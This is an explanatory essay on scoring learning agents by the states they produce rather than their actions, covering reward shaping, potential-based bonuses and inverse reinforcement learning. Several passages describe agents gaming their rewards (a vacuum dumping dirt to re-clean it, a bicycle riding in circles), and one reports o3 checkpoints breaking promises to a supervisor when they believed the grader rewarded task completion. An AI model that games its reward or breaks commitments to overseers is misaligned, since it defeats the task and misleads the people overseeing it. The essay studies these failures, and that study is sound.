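# Rewarding outcomes rather than actions: the case for state-based evaluation in learning agents and its limits

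## States, actions and histories: what an evaluator can score

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot with cameras and motors, a chess program, or a language model that edits files on a computer. Its builders need a way to tell good performance from bad, especially when the agent learns, because a learning algorithm pushes the agent towards whatever scores well. State-based evaluation scores the agent on the states of the world it brings about, while action-based evaluation scores it on the actions it takes, whatever state results. For example, a cleaning robot could earn points for a clean floor or for vacuuming.

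The standard textbooks advise scoring the state of the floor. Whether this advice holds depends on how one defines "state", "reward" and "goal", and readers can easily take it too strongly.

### A world with two squares

*Intelligent Agents* (2010), a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, explains the basic terms with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B, each clean or dirty. The agent perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. Everything it senses and acts on is its environment.

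A state is a description of the world at one moment, in as much detail as the model allows. Here the agent's location and the condition of each of the two squares are enough, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states.

A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each situation. The simplest sensible policy for the vacuum is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. In *Making Complex Decisions*, a later chapter of the same book, Russell and Norvig show why the agent needs a rule rather than a list of moves. They use a 4 × 3 grid where each move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and slips sideways otherwise. The list "up, up, right, right, right" reaches the goal only about a third of the time, since one slip usually makes the remaining moves useless. A policy gives an action for every square where the agent might end up.

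Together, these pieces form a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (including a starting state), the actions available in each, a transition model P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function, which assigns numbers that a designer can use to train the agent or to plan for it. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, note that this is best understood as a restriction on the state, which has to include everything about the past that affects the future. If the vacuum's motor burns out after a thousand uses, the state has to include the number of uses so far.

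Running a policy produces a history, also called a trajectory: the sequence of states and actions from the start up to some moment. The return is the sum of the rewards over a history, often with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, one point per step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so even an endless history gets a finite total. Reinforcement learning is the business of adjusting a policy, by trial and error, so that the expected return goes up.

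### What a reward can depend on

Reward functions come in several forms, and the vacuum world has room for all of them.

- R(s) depends on the state alone: one point for each clean square at each time step.
- R(s, a) depends on the state and the action: one point whenever the agent sucks, or minus one whenever it moves.
- R(s, a, s′) depends also on the state that follows: one point whenever a dirty square turns clean. (A vacuum that dumps its dirt back on the floor can collect this one indefinitely.)
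- A reward on whole histories can depend on anything that happened: one point at the end if A became clean before B did.

The forms R(s), R(s, a) and R(s, a, s′) are all Markov rewards, meaning that they depend on nothing earlier than the current state. Russell and Norvig mostly use R(s), and they note in a footnote to *Making Complex Decisions* that allowing R(s, a, s′) changes nothing fundamental. A designer can always enlarge the state to record the last action and the state before it, which turns a reward on actions into a reward on states. Whether a score counts as state-based therefore depends partly on what the designer includes in the state.

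It also helps to keep apart two questions that people tend to run together. One is whether the score depends on states or on actions. The other is whether it depends only on the present or also on the past. All four combinations exist:

| | Present step only | Past as well |
|---|---|---|
| **States** | a point for each square that is clean now | a point if both squares are clean and A became clean first |
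| **Actions** | a point for sucking now | a point for sucking, unless the agent also sucked on the step before |

Someone who complains that a state score "ignores how the result came about" may be objecting that it ignores the order of events or that it ignores the actions taken, and the remedies differ. The rule that A must become clean first doesn't mention actions, but a reward on the eight states still can't express it. Once both squares are clean, the states don't show which was cleaned first, so the evaluator needs memory. A designer who dislikes the noise of the motor can penalize the present action without any memory.

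### The last state, or all of them

State-based evaluation can also score intermediate states, not only the final one. The performance measure in *Intelligent Agents* evaluates a sequence of environment states. For their vacuum-cleaner agent, Russell and Norvig suggest one point per clean square per time step, over a lifetime of 1,000 steps.

Suppose two vacuums start on A with both squares dirty. The first sucks, moves right and sucks again, after which both squares stay clean. Its states earn 0, 1, 1 and then 2 points for each of the remaining 997 steps, for a total of 1,996. The second sits idle until there is just enough time left to do the same three things, and earns 4 points. A score based only on the final state gives both vacuums 2 points, although someone living with that floor would presumably prefer the first.

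The same point applies to behaviour in the grid world. Two squares are exits that end the run, one worth +1 and the other −1, and every ordinary square also carries a reward. When that reward is −0.04, the best policy is to take the long way round to avoid slipping into the bad exit. Below about −1.63, the best policy is to head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one. Above zero, it is to avoid both exits and stay in the grid forever. The best policy changes because of the reward for ordinary squares, since the exits are worth the same in every case.

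Adding up the scores is itself a choice. Russell and Norvig derive it from an assumption they call stationarity: if two futures begin with the same state, you rank them exactly as you would with that state removed. Under this assumption, the only coherent ways to value a sequence of states are the plain sum and the discounted sum. Neither sum settles every preference between sequences. Suppose one vacuum always keeps exactly one square clean, while another keeps both clean half the time and neither clean the other half. One point per clean square gives them the same average. A designer who prefers the first vacuum has to build that preference into R(s), for example by penalizing two dirty squares more than twice as much as one.

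Russell and Norvig also require the measure to evaluate states of the *environment*, not of the agent. If the score depended on the agent's own opinion of how things went, the agent could get a perfect score by deluding itself.

### Training signal, test metric, goal

So far "the score" has meant a single thing, but in practice it can be a training signal, a test metric or the agent's goal, and these can differ. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) discusses a simplified coding agent whose training signal is the number of test cases it passes plus a rating from another model. Before release, the developers look at other evidence, such as evaluations they kept out of training, which serves as a test metric. The agent's goal, which nobody writes down, is whatever the trained agent ends up pursuing.

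An agent rewarded for reaching a sensible state can still learn a different goal. In a well-known example from 2022, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions in passing, a game-playing agent earned reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. The two looked the same on the training levels.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that policy-gradient training doesn't imply that a sufficiently clever agent will come to pursue the reward number itself. Some people had expected this mismatch, which is different from the earlier one. Policy-gradient methods run the agent, observe the reward, and then alter the network so that the computations behind well-rewarded behaviour become more likely to recur in similar situations. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves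 into an agent", and argues that reward doesn't give the agent an objective. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. This strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are for recognising trash, grabbing it and dropping it in the can. If the robot later works out that the button produces the reward, nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to go after the button.

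Turner rejects the argument that training should produce agents that seek reward because it selects for high reward. The same argument would imply that humans pursue inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, spreading their genes), since evolution selected for it, but they mostly don't. Also, if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a target, and the target is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the target and approaching red things.

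Paul Christiano gave the main reply, in the comments under Turner's essay. He wrote that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task, so gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the network) should favour the first over time. This argument depends on how often seeking reward and completing the task call for different actions during training. In the red-object case they never do, so neither policy has an advantage. But Christiano called perfect agreement between reward and task "an extremely strong condition", and another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes, on Turner's side of this exchange, answered that an agent that already cares about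 the task may avoid experiences that would change that, and that other pressures in training can favour a policy that scores a little lower.

Language models are a harder case because they have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's essay states that it did not analyse this case. Højmark and colleagues tested it on saved intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In some copies' documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the others', the two preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a task and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time after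 learning that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

This is good evidence that more reinforcement learning made the model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. It is not quite a refutation of Turner, whose "reward optimizer" is an agent that reliably picks reward without task completion over task completion without reward, a choice this experiment doesn't pose. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader only as a means to something else. Still, Christiano's prediction looks a good deal better than it did in 2022, at least for language models. *Physics of RL* (2026) offers a toy mathematical model of why this might happen. A habit of reasoning about the grader can carry over from one training environment to the next, while a trick that suits one environment often can't, so the habit gains ground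 as training gets more varied. (The model assumes that the habit gives some advantage to begin with.)

"State-based" describes how an agent is scored, not the agent that training produces. Rewarding a robot vacuum for clean floors may produce a machine that aims at clean floors, one that aims at the reward, or one that sucks by reflex whenever it senses dirt, and all three can earn the same score.

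### A weak thesis and a strong one

Russell and Norvig's general rule is to design the performance measure around "what one actually wants in the environment" rather than around how one thinks the agent should behave. Sutton and Barto similarly say that reward should tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". This is the weak thesis, a design rule that prefers scores on states by default but allows exceptions. Russell and Norvig themselves would consider penalizing the vacuum for using electricity and making noise, and in Sutton and Barto's example, a robot arm loses a little reward for jerky movement.

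The strong thesis is that *only* states should count, so that two histories which pass through the same states always deserve the same score, whatever the agent did in between. Neither textbook argues for this. The thesis also depends on how much the state includes. Russell and Norvig want an automated taxi to commit few traffic violations. If the taxi runs a red light on the way to the airport, the final state, with the passenger at the airport, does not show it. A sequence of states that covers traffic lights and the taxi's position does, so a defender of the strong thesis can score the violation. But if the state may record anything at all, up to a full log of the agent's actions, then the strong thesis rules nothing out. It has content only if the designer fixes in advance what the state describes.

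A single convincing case in which different actions led to the same states, and the difference mattered, would refute the strong thesis but only add an exception to the weak one. A critic of the weak thesis would have to show that scoring actions usually works better, for instance because designers can judge what an agent does far more reliably than they can measure what results.

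## Why scores for behaviour can be earned without results

The main argument for the weak thesis is that an agent can often earn a score for behaviour without producing the result the designer had in mind. Written out, it goes like this:

1. A designer wants some result, and scores a behaviour because it usually goes along with that result. The behaviour is a sign of the result.
2. A capable optimiser (any process that is good at finding high scores) will produce the sign as cheaply as it can.
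3. The cheapest way to produce the sign doesn't go through the result.
4. So the score goes up and the result never arrives.

Step 3 is a claim about a particular environment, and it can be false. It is easy to skip because the usual examples make it look obvious.

### A vacuum that makes its own dirt

In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig consider scoring a vacuum-cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A rational agent can maximize this score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it all back on the floor and cleaning it up again. They use this example to support their general rule of rewarding outcomes rather than actions, and so they reward clean squares instead.

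For a numerical example, we can give the two-square vacuum an extra action, Dump, which puts dirt back on the agent's square. Both squares start dirty, the agent starts on A, and the run lasts eight steps.

| Step | Suck and dump | Clean squares | Honest cleaning | Clean squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | suck | 1 | suck | 1 |
| 2 | dump | 0 | move right | 1 |
| 3 | suck | 1 | suck | 2 |
| 4 | dump | 0 | wait | 2 |
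| 5 to 8 | suck, dump, suck, dump | 1, 0, 1, 0 | wait | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

If the designer gives one point each time the agent sucks up dirt, sucking and dumping scores 4 and cleaning without dumping scores 2. No policy can score more than 4, because after each suck the agent needs at least one step before there is dirt under it again. If the designer instead gives one point for each clean square after every step, sucking and dumping still scores 4, but cleaning without dumping scores 14, the most any policy can get.

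An agent rewarded for each suck can also leave the floor clean. It could suck on A, move right, suck, dump, suck, dump, suck and wait. This sequence earns the same 4 points for sucking as keeping the floor dirty, but it ends with both squares clean and would earn 12 under the other score. Since the reward for sucking is equal, how clean the floor is depends on which policy training happens to find.

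The obvious precaution of rewarding the agent for sucking only when there is dirt can make the results worse. Suppose the designer instead rewards every suck, whether or not there is dirt. The best policy is then to stay on square A and suck eight times, which keeps A clean throughout and leaves B dirty, for a clean-square score of 8. If the reward requires real dirt, the agent has a reason to make dirt, and the clean-square score can drop to 4.

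### Chess, and the price of paying only at the end

In *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Sutton and Barto recommend giving a chess-playing agent +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 for draws and for every position before the end. They advise against rewarding it for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because it might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. If a designer also rewarded each capture with the piece's conventional value, such as 9 for a queen, an agent that took only the queen and was then checkmated would score 9 − 1 = 8, while one that won without capturing anything would score 1.

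A beginner rewarded only for winning may never earn a reward. Parr (2024), in lecture slides called *Shaping*, gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. A trainer who waits for the whole performance may never give a treat, so the trainer rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. Psychologists call this shaping. The trainer keeps changing what earns a treat, which works with a pet, but Parr doubts that it is practical with a robot. Designers of learning agents more often add a fixed bonus for progress to the reward for the task itself.

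Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into what can go wrong. Their agent had to learn to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. (Some later accounts put the circles around the goal.)

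The bicycle can earn reward by riding in circles if it is rewarded for approaching the goal but not penalised for moving away. On a circle of radius 50 metres, with the goal outside it, the bicycle gets 100 metres closer during one part of each lap and 100 metres further away during the rest. If the reward is proportional to the metres gained, every lap earns the reward for 100 metres of progress and leaves the bicycle where it started. Parr describes the same failure in a robot footballer that gets a bonus for reaching the ball. It "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score.

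Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Four places lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between places costs 1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Going straight from the first place to the goal earns −3 + 100 = 97. Now add a bonus of 3 for each move right between places. The direct route now earns 106, but a move right followed by a move left earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. Another round trip before finishing always adds a point, so the agent scores highest by never reaching the goal.

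### Charging for the way back

A natural fix is to penalise undoing whatever the bonus rewards. In the vacuum world, the designer would add 1 for each square cleaned and subtract 1 for each square dirtied, so that sucking up dirt and dumping it again earns nothing. In Klassen's row of places, a move to the left would carry an extra penalty of 3. A round trip would then earn 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

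Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a theorem. (The last author is the Russell of the textbook.) Attach to each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. For a move from s to s′, add to the ordinary reward the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The potential can be any number the designer likes, such as the count of clean squares or minus the distance to the goal. Along a history s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted bonuses add up to

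(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. A loop ends in the state where it began, so without discounting its bonuses add up to zero.

Discounting complicates this, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, because a loop can then earn a positive bonus. Take γ = 0.9 and a state with potential −10. Staying there earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 10. An agent that leaves at once for a state with potential 0, and stays there, also earns 10, all on the first step. If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as n grows. Every policy then receives the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀),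 so looping gives no advantage, unlike in the bicycle example.

This is also why the theorem holds. Let Q(s, a) be the best expected return available after taking action a in state s. The bonus lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s), which is the same for every action, so the ranking of actions in each state doesn't change. The task therefore has the same optimal policies with or without the bonus, whatever the transition probabilities and the original reward. Klassen adds that the bonus also lowers the value of any policy in state s by Φ(s), so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

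Tasks that end need one more condition, and the usual convention, according to Bahrpeyma, is to set the potential to zero in every final state. In chess, for example, the potential could be the player's material minus the opponent's, with no discounting. Capturing a queen then adds 9 and losing one subtracts 9, so the bonus has the right form. But if the potential isn't reset at the end, a player who is checkmated while a queen ahead keeps the 9 and finishes with 8 points, as before. When the final potential is zero, the last move cancels whatever bonus the player has built up, so the total bonus for every game is zero. The agent can then use captures as guidance without coming to prefer them to winning.

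The theorem also shows that only bonuses of this form are safe in every environment. If a bonus is not a difference of potentials, then for some transition probabilities and some original reward, no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates this half of the theorem in an appendix.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose the bonuses around some loop add up to 1, in an environment where each lap earns −0.5 in the original task. The best policy for that task never runs a lap, but with the bonus each lap earns a net 0.5. If the bonuses instead add up to −1 and each lap earns 0.5 in the original task, the agent will avoid laps it should run. So a bonus that is safe in every environment has to add up to zero around every loop. Any such bonus is a difference of potentials. To show this, fix any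 state x and define Φ(s) = F(x, s). The loop from x to s to s′ and back to x adds up to zero, and so does the loop from x to s′ and back. Subtracting one from the other gives F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

With discounting, the test compares routes of equal length instead of checking loops. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that a reward comes from a potential if its discounted total is the same along any two routes with the same start, end and length, provided that some state can reach every other state and can also return to itself in one step.

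Safety in every environment is a demanding standard, and a designer who knows the environment can sometimes safely use bonuses that don't meet it. If the bicycle had been on a one-way track, rewarding progress would have done no harm.

The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning, and a badly chosen potential can slow learning down. A good potential estimates how much reward the agent can still get from each state. Ng and colleagues tried this on a grid where the agent walked between opposite corners, with a reward of −1 for each step and a 0.8 probability that each move went as intended. Their potential was the negative of the estimated number of steps remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag, so the bonus rewarded subgoals. They report substantial reductions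 in learning time.

Sutton and Barto write in a footnote that a designer's knowledge of *how* to do the task belongs in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates, not in the reward. Potential-based bonuses fit this advice better than they may seem to. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for several standard algorithms such a bonus produces the same updates as starting the agent with Φ as its initial estimates. The bonus therefore guides learning without changing the goal. Bahrpeyma warns against extending this equivalence without qualification to neural networks, or to agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of their estimates.

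### When the means is a state

In chess, controlling the centre and being a queen ahead are states of the board, not actions. Sutton and Barto object to rewarding them because they are means to winning. This suggests that a score on states should fail in the same way as a score on actions if the states it rewards are only means.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a three-state example to show how badly this can fail. The agent spends most of its time in a "common" state with reward 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the "instrumental goal", a state with reward −1. It can stay there indefinitely or move to the "terminal goal", which has a large reward M, and then return to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

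With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends about 98% of its time in the common state and about 1% in each of the others, for an average reward of 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer specifies every reward correctly except the one at the instrumental goal, where a bonus for getting that far turns −1 into +1. Under this faulty reward, staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step, while always moving on earns an average of 0.99. The best policy is therefore to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible average. This happens even though the faulty reward at the instrumental goal is only a hundredth of the reward at the final goal.

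An appendix to the extended version, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), gives the exact threshold. If the common state gives no reward, parking at the means earns more than pursuing the end when the reward for the means exceeds a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the reward for the end. This threshold depends on how long the agent has to wait between visits to the end. It is just under 1% for ε = 0.01 and one sixteenth for ε = 1/15, so in the second case rewarding the means a twentieth as much as the end would do no harm.

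Their theorem applies when a designer partly confuses reward with *value*. The value of a state is roughly how much better than average the agent can expect to do from there on, so a useful means has high value even when its reward is negative. Suppose the designer scores each state by (1 − β) times its reward plus β times its value. However small β is, the best policy under this score stays at the means whenever ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For a 10% mix, ε below 1/30 and M above 900 are enough. The theorem fixes β first and then picks the environment, so it shows that slight mixing is disastrous in some environments, but not that it is disastrous in most.

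Marklund and colleagues think two properties make an environment dangerous in this way:

- Some states have high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

The proof covers only the three-state example and leaves a general theorem to future work, but the two properties also occur in other settings. In chess, for example, winning ends the game, while a player who is a queen ahead can often prolong it. An agent that earns a point on every move for being a queen ahead therefore has a reason not to deliver checkmate.

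A real case comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, researchers trained an agent on a reward function learned from human feedback, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high as the agent went up the ladder, which suggests that it included the value of being near the key, though this interpretation is based on one recording rather than a controlled test.

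Still, there is good reason to expect learned rewards to have this fault. People comparing two short clips of play tend to prefer the one that leaves the player better placed, but the standard method assumes that they only add up the reward within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the method learns the value function itself (up to a constant), which corresponds to β = 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and people who estimate value perfectly. In the three-state example with β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the agent parks whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer clips, the method learns some mixture of reward and value.

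The potential function fixes this case too. The agent receives 1 for arriving at the instrumental goal, loses it on leaving, and receives nothing for staying. The total bonus never exceeds 1, so its effect on the average goes to zero as the run gets longer, and the best policy moves on to the end goal. The designer still uses the knowledge that this state is a good place to be on the way to somewhere else, but rewards the change of state rather than the state itself. In practice, these rewards may have to be rather exact. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Knox and others on rewarding each action by its "advantage", which measures how far it falls short of the best available action. Using the true advantage as the reward preserves the optimal policies, but when the reward only approximated it, agents did poorly in a set of test environments.

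### Which premise does the work

A capable optimiser looks for the easiest way to earn points, whether they reward clean squares or the act of cleaning, so this tendency can't be a reason to prefer states to actions. It does explain why a bad score can look fine for a while. A vacuum that hasn't yet discovered the Dump action earns its 2 points by actually cleaning.

An agent can't necessarily earn the score without the result just because the behaviour is only a sign of it. Suppose the agent has no Dump action and is again rewarded for each suck of real dirt. It can earn at most 2, and only by cleaning both squares, though it may do so late because nothing rewards promptness. Sucking is still only a sign of a clean floor and the optimiser is as capable as before, but the agent can no longer get the sign without the result. The crucial premise is therefore step 3, which isn't specific to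 states or actions, since it holds both for riding towards the goal and for sitting at the top of a ladder.

Actions fail this test more often than states because designers nearly always want an action for the sake of something else, and an agent can usually repeat it. When a designer wants a state for its own sake, the agent can't earn the reward without achieving that state, as long as the measurement is accurate and the agent can't falsify it. The argument therefore supports rewarding ends, and it supports rewarding states only where the end is a state, such as a clean floor or a checkmate. It also allows rewarding means, provided that the agent loses that reward when it gives them up.

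A designer who rewards ends still has to know what they are. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe chess as one of the "very limited domains" where one can simply write them down. Even a clean floor is mostly a means to a pleasant house. A vacuum that could lock the front door might keep the floor clean by shutting the family out, and Russell and Norvig's one point per clean square would reward it for as long as they were outside.

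## Why rewards on states carry over to changed environments

A second argument for scoring states is that the scores remain useful when the environment changes. They specify the aim and leave the agent free to find another plan, whereas a score on actions amounts to a plan that worked in one environment.

Suppose a designer rewards the two-square vacuum for sucking when there is dirt, for the command "right" on a clean A, and for the command "left" on a clean B. This works until a repair shop connects the motors the wrong way round. On a clean A, "right" now pushes the machine against the wall, where it can earn the same point on every step without ever reaching B. If the designer had instead given one point per clean square, the reward would still favour getting to B. The agent would have to learn the new wiring, but the reward could stay the same.

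Rewarding states helps in a changed environment only if the agent can learn or plan again. A vacuum whose policy is frozen when it leaves the shop will drive into the wall whether it was trained with rewards for states or for actions.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Most of the evidence comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches an expert and infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. The learner could instead copy the expert's actions. If a reward describes the task better than the actions do, inferring one should work better than copying when the environment changes.

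Inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it explains any expert. Researchers usually exclude such cases by assuming that the expert is slightly random and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the expected return including a bonus for randomness. How often the expert chooses each action in a state then shows how much better one action is than another in that state.

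They don't show why it is better. An action may bring reward at once or lead somewhere useful. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, restates a result that economists proved in 2002: two rewards on states and actions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by

γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

for some function Φ of the state, where E is the average over the next states that the action can lead to. This is the potential-based bonus from the previous section, with one change that turns out to matter. Instead of using the state the agent actually reaches, the learner has folded the *old* environment's next states into a reward for the action.

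Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show the damage with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and from either the agent returns to S. The true reward is +1 in A and −1 in B, without discounting. Now add the bonus with Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1. This moves the reward one step earlier:

| State and action | True reward | With the bonus |
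|---|---|---|
| S, action a | 0 | +1 |
| S, action b | 0 | −1 |
| A, return to S | +1 | 0 |
| B, return to S | −1 | 0 |

Under both rewards, the agent repeatedly goes to A. If we then swap the effects of the two actions, b earns the higher true reward, but the agent still gets the other reward for a. Taking a now leads to B and loses the agent a point of true reward every round.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a more general negative result. If behaviour depends on a reward only through its average over next states, no learner can guarantee that a reward inferred under one set of dynamics will have the right optimal policies under another. If behaviour is also unaffected by potential-based bonuses, the guarantee fails even for a change of discount factor. These results allow the reward to depend on the whole step (s, a, s′), so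 a learner may be able to avoid these limits by considering a narrower class of rewards.

### Rewards disentangled from the dynamics

Fu and colleagues restrict the learner to rewards on states. They call a learned reward r′ *disentangled* with respect to the true reward r and a set of dynamics if both give the same optimal policy under every transition model T in the set:

π\*(r′, T) = π\*(r, T)

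The paper's Theorem 5.1 gives conditions under which a learner can recover a disentangled reward. Suppose the true reward r(s) depends only on the state, and the learner finds another state-only reward r′(s) that explains the expert's behavior in the training environment, so that the Q-functions for r and r′ differ only by some function f(s). Then r′ is disentangled with respect to *all* dynamics if the training environment is "decomposable".

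The proof explains the condition. If r and r′ produce the same behaviour, then

r′(s) − r(s) = γE[f(s′)] − f(s)

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. If each action has a deterministic effect, every state the agent can reach from s in one step must have the same value of f. Two states are linked if some state leads to both in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked. In that case f is constant, and r′ equals the true reward plus a constant, which doesn't change the agent's decisions.

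A reward on states can also go wrong in the three-state example, which isn't decomposable. A and B are linked because S leads to both, but neither is linked to S. Suppose the learned reward is 10 lower than the true reward in S and 10 higher in A and B. The agent alternates between S and the other two states, so the changes cancel on every round trip and the reward still fits the expert's behaviour equally well. In a new environment where the agent can stay put and the way to A is blocked, the true reward favours staying in S, at 0 per step, over B, at −1. The learned reward is −10 for S and 9 for B, so it favours B.

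Theorem 5.2 states the converse, that a reward disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend on the state alone. This is correct for rewards on states and actions. In an environment where every action has the same effect, a true reward on states gives no reason to prefer any action, so the learned reward must not either. Fu and colleagues also state the theorem for rewards on (s, a, s′), where it is too strong. The true reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), calculated from the state reached, isn't a function of s alone, yet by Ng and colleagues' theorem it has the same optimal policies as the true reward under any dynamics. Transfer fails when the learned reward contains facts about where actions led in the old environment.

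Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), tries to keep those facts out. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's moves from the agent's, and rewards the agent for moves that look like the expert's. The classifier gives each move a score

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

and estimates the probability that it came from the expert as exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where π(a | s) is the agent's own probability of taking that action. Once the agent matches the expert, the classifier can do no better than one half, which makes f equal to the logarithm of the expert's action probability. This is the action's advantage in the training environment, and on its own it would be a poor thing to carry elsewhere. But if the true reward depends only on the state, actions have certain effects and the environment is decomposable, the split is unique. Up to constants, g is the true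 reward and h is the value of each state. The designer keeps g and throws h away.

### The maze and the ant

Fu and colleagues first tried random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where the agent earned 1 point for any action taken in one state. A learner that could use only states recovered this reward, while one that could also use actions found a version distorted by a bonus.

The experiments on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) changed the environment between learning the reward and using it. In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the way round the wall was on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and its two front legs were shrunk and disabled for the test. In each task, a new policy was trained on the learned reward in the changed environment. It was compared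 with a transferred policy that imitated the expert and with an agent trained on the true reward. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reran the AIRL parts of these experiments.

| | Maze | Ant | Maze, rerun | Ant, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward on states | −8.82 | 130.3 | −8.07 | 175.51 |
| Learned reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 | −19.28 | 46.12 |
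| Copied policy | −29.9 | −58.8 | | |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 | | |

In the maze, the reward on states did almost as well as the true reward. The reward that could use actions did slightly worse than copying, because it favored the old path, which was now blocked. The reward on states was less successful with the ant, which turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs but earned only 41% as much as it did with the true reward. The rerun produced the same ordering with smaller gaps.

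Other replications are mixed. *f-IRL* (2020), which describes another way to learn a reward, reports 232.5 on the ant, though for its best run rather than an average. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) couldn't get the altered ant to relearn walking at all with its variant of AIRL, and suggests that the redesign of the ant's body, which also lengthened two legs, may have helped the original result. Restricting the reward to states is no guarantee either. Fu and colleagues gave the same restriction to an older method that judges whole trajectories, and it scored −41.8 in the maze and −43.4 on the ant. (It had trouble learning most tasks even without a change of environment.)

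Not every reward on states carries over when a wall moves. A reward for standing in the gap on the left is useless once the gap is on the right. Standing there was only a means to the goal, like reaching the top of the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge. In AIRL, rewards for such intermediate states belong in h, the part that the designer discards.

### If the true reward includes actions

The theorems assume that the true reward depends only on the state, and they show how to recover it. They can't show that a given task has such a reward. Some goals are about actions themselves, and many ordinary tasks include a small penalty for effort.

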